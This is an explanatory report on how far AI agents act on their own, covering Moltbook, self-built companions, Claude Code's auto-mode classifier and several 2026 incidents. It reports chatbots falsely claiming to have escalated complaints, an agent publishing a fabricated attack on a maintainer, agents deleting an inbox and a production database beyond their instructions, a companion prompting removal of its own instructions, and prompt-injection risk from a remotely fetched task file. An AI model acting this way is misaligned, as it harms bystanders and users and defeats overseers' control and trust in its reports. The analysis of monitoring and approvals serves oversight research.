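A chatbot's statement that it has escalated a complaint may be weak evidence that it did so. Suppose, hypothetically, that a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has passed on her complaint. The chatbot writes "I've escalated this" in 95% of conversations where it has escalated the complaint, but also in 90% of those where it hasn't. The message multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so she should raise her estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. If the chatbot made the claim in only 1% of conversations without an escalation,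 her odds would rise 95-fold and her estimate should be about 91%. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how often the chatbot makes the claim when it is false, which a user can't measure in a single conversation.

### Accurate prompts, tool results and logs

A chatbot's statements about itself can still be reliable. Employees also learn what they are allowed to do from instructions rather than introspection, and they check a screen to see whether a form has gone through their employer's system. A developer can give a model the same kind of information.

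In the invented shop, the system prompt could state that staff decide claims above $50. The tool that submits a claim could return a result such as "sent to staff, not yet approved". A model that reported this result accurately would tell the customer with the $400 claim that staff decide. ChatGPT's answers about which model is active could be reliable for the same reason, if OpenAI's software supplies that model's name with each message.

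Logs allow someone to check the chatbot's account later. If ChatGPT had been able to file reports, the reporting software, rather than the model, could have shown Brooks a receipt only after a successful submission, with a case number he could have quoted to customer support. Developers can also test for false claims before release by asking the chatbot for actions it cannot perform and counting how often it claims to have performed them.

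These measures depend on the company keeping the information correct. xAI published Grok's system prompt after the May 2025 incident, but old code still caused trouble in July. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it matches what the software sends to the model. The model may also misreport a correct tool result, so the receipt should go directly to the user.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current version, dated October 29, 2026, as organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". ChatGPT's claim to have escalated the conversation would fail the requirement to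 be truthful about what it does, and its claim about automatic flags would fail the requirement to be truthful about its uncertainty. A compliant reply would have told Brooks that ChatGPT could not file a report or see whether any system had flagged the chat, and that he should contact OpenAI's support staff.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new Model Spec to be similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so it probably won't change much by itself. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec partly a target, which it uses to train and evaluate its models, and does not present it as a guarantee. For a user who needs to know whether a complaint has reached a person, a case number that support staff can look up is still much better evidence than the chatbot's word.

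## Moltbook and self-built companions: agents that act on a timer

Grok and ChatGPT made their misleading statements in reply to users. Some newer products also run when nobody has written to them, and may then post on a website, look something up or message their owner. Because no request explains these actions, people can easily conclude that they were the software's own idea. A timer, known as a scheduled wake-up or heartbeat, starts the model in these cases. A person sets the timer but often leaves open what the model will do.

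### From a timer to a message

OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant running on the owner's computer. It began as a lobster-themed program named Clawdbot and changed its name after trademark trouble with Anthropic, according to the blog post *Best Of Moltbook*. In OpenClaw and similar programs, a wake-up has five steps:

1. The timer goes off, either at a fixed interval or after the user has been silent for a set time.
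2. The software puts together a text for the model, with a persona, rules, notes from earlier runs and usually the current time.
3. The model writes an output, which may be a message, a request to use a tool such as web search, or a marker for no action.
4. The software carries out the output or blocks it, depending on what checks the developer has built in.
5. The software saves a record, which it may give to the model at a later wake-up.

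*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of security risks, names three files that supply most of the text in the second step. SOUL.md describes the agent's beliefs and personality, HEARTBEAT.md contains instructions for what to do on waking, and MEMORY.md carries information from one session to the next. The owner usually writes or adapts these files, though the model can often edit them later.

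The companion program pulse, one of the twelve projects that Feng and colleagues inspected, uses a prompt that lets the model choose between exploration, creation, outreach and rest. Even if the model picks rest, the software saves a short note about the episode and includes it in later wake-ups. The companion may then tell its user what it "did" while they were away.

The owner therefore determines when the model runs and what it can do, while the model's output determines which of the permitted actions happens. How much is left to the model depends on the instructions. If the heartbeat file contains an instruction to post the weather forecast every morning, the model chooses only the wording. With pulse, the owner may have no idea what the model will do when it next runs.

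### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site like Reddit, where people could read but only AI agents were supposed to post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, most of them running on OpenClaw.

An owner connected an agent to Moltbook by giving it the site's instructions, which added a wake-up task. Willison reproduces part of the task in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. Every four hours, the agent was to download a file from Moltbook's website and follow the instructions in it. Willison remarked that everyone had better hope the site's owner never abused this arrangement and nobody hacked the site. Whoever controlled the file could change what thousands of agents did at their next wake-up without asking their owners.

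Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and joining a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control. Willison found a lot of "expected science fiction slop" but also useful tips, such as one agent's account of how it had learned to operate its owner's Android phone.

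Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts on X about the site were fake, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. It says that much of Moltbook was probably written by bots, but that readers often could not tell whether a person had steered a particular post.

The site's weak security made this harder still. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and the data showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let anyone post as any agent.

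### What the timing of posts revealed

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents running on a timer from those that people were prompting by hand. An agent that posts only when its timer triggers it should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person prompting it at arbitrary times should make those intervals less regular.

Li measured how regularly an account posted with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a score of about 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

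The data covered 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Of those 9,838, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced, and the other 29.9% fell in between.

A security breach took Moltbook offline on January 31. When it returned on February 3, agents could not post until their owners logged them in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. People who were actively steering their agents would notice the restart first, so Li took this to confirm that irregular timing indicates human involvement.

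Li also traced six topics that had made headlines. For each, Li found the earliest post containing the topic's keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the topic was before the breach and after the restart.

| Topic | First poster's timing | Share before and after | Size of the fall | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | 2.53-fold | Probably human |
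| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | 2.88-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Not given | 2.48-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 0.43%, then 0.06% | 7.22-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 17.2%, then 4.4% | 3.93-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 0.75%, then 0.48% | 1.55-fold | Unclear |

Four of the six topics therefore showed signs of human involvement, and none could be shown to have started with an agent running on a timer. The affectionate phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", as many did.

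The agents' conversations were also shallow. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human social networks. Li presents these patterns as characteristic of autonomous interaction, but the figures seem to cover all the comments in the sample, whether a person or a timer prompted them. Four accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments in the first part of the collection. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The figures show that Moltbook as a whole had little real conversation, but they don't show how timer-run agents behave when people leave them alone.

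### What the timing cannot show

The restart is weaker evidence than it seems, because timer-run agents also needed a person to log them in, and the first accounts to return may have had the most attentive owners. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts this account, writing that timer-run agents resumed before people re-engaged and made up 47.9% of the classified accounts between February 3 and 6. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, since Li puts it at 44 hours but the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

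That gap may have distorted the scores. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and its record has 20 four-hour gaps plus one of 68 hours while the site was down. Its coefficient of variation is about 1.9, so Li's thresholds would class this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Li describes discarding gaps of less than a second but does not mention discarding the outage. If the outage stayed in, the restart test is partly circular, because any account that had posted before the breach and came back within six hours has such a gap in its record.

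The method also makes agents look less autonomous the more often they stay silent. If a timer wakes a model every four hours and the model posts on a random fraction *p* of those occasions, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that always posts scores 0, while one that posts a quarter of the time scores 0.87 and falls into the ambiguous group. To score below 0.5, an agent has to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. The agents that Li counts as most autonomous may therefore be the ones that least often used their option not to post.

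The largest difficulty is that the timing of a post is some evidence of who started the model, but little evidence of who chose the subject. An owner could write "found a religion" into SOUL.md and let the timer trigger the posts, which would look autonomous even though the owner chose the subject. A post would look human if its owner typed "post something" at three in the morning, even if the model chose what to write about. Li acknowledges that an owner may have an agent post advertisements on a regular schedule, and that the study had no accounts whose true operation was known.

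A drop in posts on a topic after the restart is also ambiguous. Li attributes the drop in hostile posts to absent humans, but the drop in "my human" posts to a disruption of Moltbook's suggestions. Both drops may also be partly due to the novelty wearing off. Of the 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, 75.4% posted nothing in the later part of the study. Li makes a good case that people were heavily involved in Moltbook, but a much weaker case about who was behind any particular post.

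10a Labs describes these agents as having "delegated agency", rather than calling them human-controlled or autonomous. People write the files that define an agent's behaviour, but the agent then reads and answers other agents' posts, which can lead to "outcomes that no single human directly controls". This describes how the software works. The firm analysed 228,684 Moltbook posts but not the agents' configuration files, so the study cannot show how much of what agents wrote came from their owners' instructions.

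Its findings about the posts do show that strangers could influence an agent. The firm classified 18.28% of the posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and 1.48% as explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal login details and to get agents to run commands on their owners' computers. An agent that reads such a post when it wakes receives it alongside its owner's instructions. The owner chose to connect the agent to Moltbook, but may never see a post that changes what the agent does next.

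Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, collected 202,213 Moltbook posts from two weeks in April and May and used an AI model to search a sample of them for strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what "we agents" are owed. Only 26 of 227 accounts made any such claims, and two accounts made 44% of them. These counts are rough, because a second AI model confirmed only 38% of the claims the first had identified. But a visitor who took such posts as the mood of all the agents on Moltbook would mostly have been reading a handful of accounts, whose prompts may have encouraged the subject.

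### Companions that write first

Outsiders had to guess how Moltbook's agents worked. People who build their own AI companions know, because they set the timers themselves.

Feng and colleagues compared companions with assistants that use the same mechanisms. An assistant generally needs a task to justify an unrequested message, whereas a companion may write just to keep in touch. The prompt for Miru, a companion, describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness and silence as a reason to send a light greeting. Feng and colleagues point out that such a greeting isn't meant to be useful, so turning it down may feel more like snubbing someone than switching off a feature.

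Some programs enforce a limit on these messages, while others instruct the model to follow one, so who has the final say varies as described earlier. In Miru, the model proposes a message, and code checks whether the user has been active recently before delivering it. The programs differ just as much in what they do when the user says no.

| Program | What a refusal becomes | What makes it hold |
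|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | A longer wait before the next invitation to play a game | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Fewer suggestions of that kind, further apart | Code, after a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA (assistant) | A declined offer that the prompt says not to repeat | The model, if it follows the prompt |
| Miru (companion) | Part of a record of how the relationship is developing | Nothing fixed, since the model interprets the record later |

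Answering "maybe later" could have different effects in Leon and Miru. Leon's model might count the reply as a refusal and suppress suggestions the user wanted, or miss that it was a polite refusal and keep making suggestions. In Miru, the reply may keep affecting how the companion treats the user long after a simple pause would have ended. Feng and colleagues found no code that would show the user Miru's record of such replies.

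### Why builders still saw a choice

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience before they started, but all ten had configured components such as memory files, timers or tools.

One participant had mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, apparently to find out what had drawn her to it, and she was moved. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this, she said it did not, because the program had only woken him and "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

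She knew how the timer worked, and saw the companion's autonomy in what she had left open. Several others did much the same. One built a file where her companion could record wishes, even ones it could never fulfil. The woman whose companion looked up the school worked hard to connect it to email so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters.

The women respected these apparent wishes but still kept control. One let her companion order takeaway food but required it to ask before paying. Another restricted hers to reading files after it had altered some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. But a third participant deleted much of her system prompt at what she described as her companion's "strong suggestion", so the model's output helped to remove some of the model's own instructions.

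These women are not typical users. They came from a single social media platform, nearly all were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and nobody checked what they reported against the software. They are still useful to study because they already knew their companions were AI, so ignorance cannot explain what they saw, and they would have learned nothing from a legally required disclosure.

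### Is perceived autonomy a mistake?

There is a good case that it is a mistake. The woman with the school had supplied the timer, the web access and the memory that mentioned the school. Her companion also had the persona of a devoted partner, so almost anything it did would sound devoted. Participants in the Day study also saw their conversations differently once they learned what had produced them. The mistake can have practical consequences too. Feng and colleagues warn that people who treat an outcome as the agent's own decision may overlook the developers who set the defaults and the users who configured the agent.

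But she did not make that error, because she said she had programmed the waking and claimed only that the companion chose what to do. The model had some decision authority, since nobody had told it to look up the school. One could test this by restoring the same files and rerunning the wake-up, perhaps with a different model. If the companion sometimes wrote a poem or did nothing instead, her settings had not determined the search.

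She also claims that the companion wanted to do it. A rerun would not support that, because a model can determine which of several things happens without any lasting wish behind the result. The blog post *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* asks whether agents' posts have real causes, and sets aside whether the agents really care about what they write. If an agent complains that its human makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, one can check whether that human and site exist.

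The same approach would work for the school. The companion's log could show whether her remark was in the text the model received and what instructions the prompt contained. If the prompt included an instruction such as "find something she cares about and surprise her", the gesture would have been the idea of whoever wrote that instruction, and the model would have chosen only the school. Without such an instruction, the model would have decided much more.

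People who see an agent as autonomous can therefore be right that it made a choice, yet have no evidence for the motive they attribute to it. They are wrong if they conclude that nobody else had any control, since the owner could have changed the prompt, removed the web access or switched off the timer.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent's unrequested action harmed someone who had never agreed to deal with it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account named MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the account appeared to belong to an AI agent, and the project requires the involvement of a human who understands any new code.

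Rathbun then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions and personal information for evidence of hypocrisy. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. It later posted an apology.

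Shambaugh immediately thought that probably no human had told the agent to write the post. Willison (2026) also took the post as the agent's own response, describing the agent on February 12 as "autonomous enough" to answer the rejection with a blog entry about the maintainer. At that point neither knew who ran the agent or what its instructions were.

The first new evidence came from the account's activity log. Rathbun had been active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was running by itself at the time, but recognised that it did not show whether somebody had told it to retaliate. Li's posting times have the same limitation, because a person could have given the software its aim beforehand.

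The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh published, describes an OpenClaw agent instructed to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to blog frequently and to set its own timed reminders for almost everything, including checking for replies to its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

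The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and reported saying only "you should act more professional" after the agent passed on complaints. (The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.) The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole", which the agent plainly failed to follow. The file did not mention Shambaugh or attacks on people who reject code.

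It is uncertain who wrote all of this. The file contained an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. Misspellings suggest that a person wrote some lines, while others read like a model's work. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on, so other agents' posts may have affected its revisions. If the model did write "Don't stand down", one of its earlier choices had become one of its settings, which makes a person's settings harder to separate from a model's choices.

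Shambaugh put the probability at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted on its own, he cites the speed of the research and writing, the invented facts, and differences in style between the agent's posts and the operator's. The operator's statement used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones. This explanation is less certain because the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, and may have made up the SOUL.md file.

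His 5% for a human impostor rests partly on a misreading of Li. He cites Li as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots, but Li's 54.8% is the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing. Those accounts make up about a tenth of all accounts in the study, and many of them may have been real agents whose owners sometimes prompted them.

If Shambaugh's main explanation is right, no person picked him as a target or decided that a rejected code change deserved a public attack; the model's output determined both, and the software published the result. People who saw an autonomous act were then right about the choice, but they were mistaken if the operator ordered the attack. The post would have read the same either way, so its angry first-person style didn't help to decide between the two explanations. The activity log, the configuration file and the operator's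 messages were much more useful, and a complete record of the agent's prompts could have settled the question.

On either explanation, the operator had far more control than the attack suggested. The operator chose to let the agent publish without review, encouraged it to answer critics on its own, and could have shut it down at any time. Shambaugh found the agent's later account of its position confused, because the agent described guidance from an operator but also claimed to have deployed itself.

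An enforced limit, such as code that held every blog post until the operator approved it, could have prevented the attack. That would have returned the final say to the operator, but the operator had told the agent not to ask and might well have approved the post without reading it.

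## Claude Code: whether approving each action is deciding

An approval step gives a person the final say only if they consider what they are approving. Otherwise the person formally has the authority but the software in effect decides, which is the reverse of the refund customer's mistake. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic has published figures on what people approve, and in August 2026 it stopped requiring approval for each action by default on most subscription plans.

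### From permission prompts to an automated check

A Claude Code user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model works on it by reading files, editing them and running commands. Under the old default settings, the software stopped before an action and showed the user the proposed command in a permission prompt. The command ran only if the user approved it. The software enforced this limit, so the model could not proceed without an answer.

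From August 14, new sessions on individual and team plans began in "auto mode" instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a classifier examines each action before it runs and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the permission prompts return.

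In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing information but tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. A person skimming the command might have noticed only that it granted access, as expected.

Claude cannot skip the classifier, but the classifier's verdicts can be wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users can switch back to approval prompts at any time, so they still choose who checks the commands, but in auto mode they no longer check most of them. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

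### What people approved

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, which they reject 39% of the time. People evidently push back when they have a proposal they can judge. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap between the two rejection rates, 39% and 3%, doesn't measure only attention.

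By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no approval prompts. Writing such a rule is a real decision, much like the manager's choice of a $50 limit in the invented shop. However, most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command.

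To find out how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do programming work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals.

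Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
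| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their refusals were unrelated to the classifier's verdicts, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that it allowed. They refused six, which suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands.

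Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Developers may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so the lower figure may be closer to their refusal rate in ordinary work.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much an approval is worth. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user approves 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. Among the commands the user has approved, about 0.89 in 1,000 are still dangerous. The approval has removed only about a tenth of the risk. (This mixes real users with paid testers, so it is an illustration, not an estimate.)

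### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had reasons to want this result. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. An outside company recruited the testers and recorded their answers, which reduces the scope for bias, but Anthropic designed the comparison and chose what to publish.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer may read more carefully when one command could reach their company's customer records. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The bias could therefore go either way, and neither effect easily explains a difference of 75 percentage points.

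The study also measured only how often the classifier let unsafe commands through, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. Anthropic does not report how often auto mode wrongly blocks safe commands. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, so the classifier lets most work through, but nobody has said how many of the blocks were justified.

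Anthropic saw a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

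Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm, an approach that does not depend on a person or software catching a dangerous command in time.

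### What experienced users do instead

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses three common terms for a supervisor's position. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop watches and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person *over* the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results. The paper calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent that works through a long task. Claude Code did ask for such approvals, so people can give them, but the tester study suggests that they cannot keep judging the actions they approve.

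Users seem to move from the first position to the second by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February when prompts were still the default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude between messages from the user.)

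Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude Code. New users check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the work run and intervene when it goes wrong. In its view, effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

That is plausible, but not all interruptions are oversight that prevents harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some people stopped it because they already had enough help. Stopping Claude from doing something dangerous was not among the five most common reasons. An interruption also has to come in time to prevent harm. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

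The model can also return a decision to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it presented a choice between approaches. Answering such a question is more like reviewing a plan, which users reject 39% of the time, than like approving a single command. But the model chooses when to ask, so its questions give the user no say over problems it fails to recognise.

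### Automation complacency

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have long known that people monitor a system less closely when it usually works, especially if they have other things to do. They call this automation complacency. A classic example is the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who did not correct their ship's course before it ran aground. Complacency is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

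Developers can become complacent about approvals without being lazy. Suppose that one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and that checking a prompt properly takes 30 seconds. A developer would spend more than eight hours checking for each dangerous command found. The other 999 prompts would be approved whether or not the developer checked them carefully, so the developer would gradually learn not to bother.

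Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August, that the design of today's agents makes this worse. They summarize their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a user of an agent is trying to get a job done while judging whether each step is correct, safe and consistent with the plan. Material that would help, such as the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and its exchanges with other programs, arrives faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts. For instance, some experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

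The second part of the argument is about skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and so the less prepared the operator is for the rare emergency that still needs a person. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to programmers who mostly review an agent's code. They also suggest that the models could get worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success in training, approvals from tired people will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next reviewer even less careful.

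The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's testers provide good evidence that attention falls within a session. Evidence of a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other activities, such as essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility and have not shown it happening in a particular product.

The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan already under way. This is a fair distinction, although Anthropic's February figures show that users do adapt to some extent, by changing how they supervise. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper replies that these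 help but cannot remove the fatigue of a long session, and that an explanation can itself persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, grouping related actions into one review, and giving reviewers regular breaks. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, but warn that such tests are also workplace surveillance, which a manager could misuse to rate staff. Anthropic's study planted errors for its testers. An employer could do the same in everyday work and give a reviewer a break after a missed error.

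Auto mode only partly fits this list. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgement, but Anthropic also uses its classifier to judge whether an action matches what the user wanted. Auto mode may make each session safer while giving the user even less practice at spotting danger. It could also help people concentrate, because someone who sees three prompts a day may read them as carefully as they would read a plan. The tester study cannot settle whether auto mode has these effects, because none of the testers had the classifier switched on.

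### The inbox that an agent would not stop deleting

Being able to intervene is useful only if the agent can be stopped in practice. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, according to her post in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

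The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer receives it. Yue remembered giving the instruction, but it was apparently no longer in the text that determined the agent's next action.

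The agent could delete messages both before and after the compaction, and her instruction to ask first was the only safeguard. A mail connection that could read and label messages but not delete them would have protected her better. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but that promise was also just text in a conversation that the software could later summarise.

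### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, lost its main database on April 24, 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Crane, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

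The agent needed an access token to do this, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

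Cursor's standing instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems the agent connects to have to enforce the limits. He also gives a lot of weight to a confession in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The list is useful where he can compare it with the written rules, but the agent's explanation that it had "guessed" is no better evidence of what happened inside the model than Grok's explanations were.

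*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, describes the same mechanism. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API carried it out, as it would for any other program. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

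Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some restricted to one project or environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. On either account, nobody at PocketOS had decided that an agent should be able to delete the company's database. The agent gained that power from a default setting and a forgotten file. A more attentive user would not have helped much, because the request reached Railway without a prompt to confirm deleting production data. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have reduced it to a minor problem.

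### What Dots must confirm

People who have never programmed now face similar choices. Dots are OpenAI's personal agents, which keep working between conversations and can use websites and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give dots goals and define what they may do alone, and a separate check runs before they act. OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers on December 2, 2026.

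OpenAI requires confirmation for several kinds of action. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes the rules for purchases, which applied to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan at the November launch. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026) covers sign-ins. The refund in the table is an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, and the last two rows come from an OpenAI help page on apps connected to ChatGPT.

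| Action | What the user must confirm | How far the confirmation reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Buying something | The items, total and card, with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan | That purchase |
| Signing in to a website with a saved login | The sign-in | The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies |
| Asking a shop for a refund under its price-match policy | The start of the request | That request |
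| Reading information in a connected app | Each reading under "Always ask"; nothing under "Allow read actions" | Depends on the setting |
| Changing something in a connected app | The change, under both of these settings | That change |

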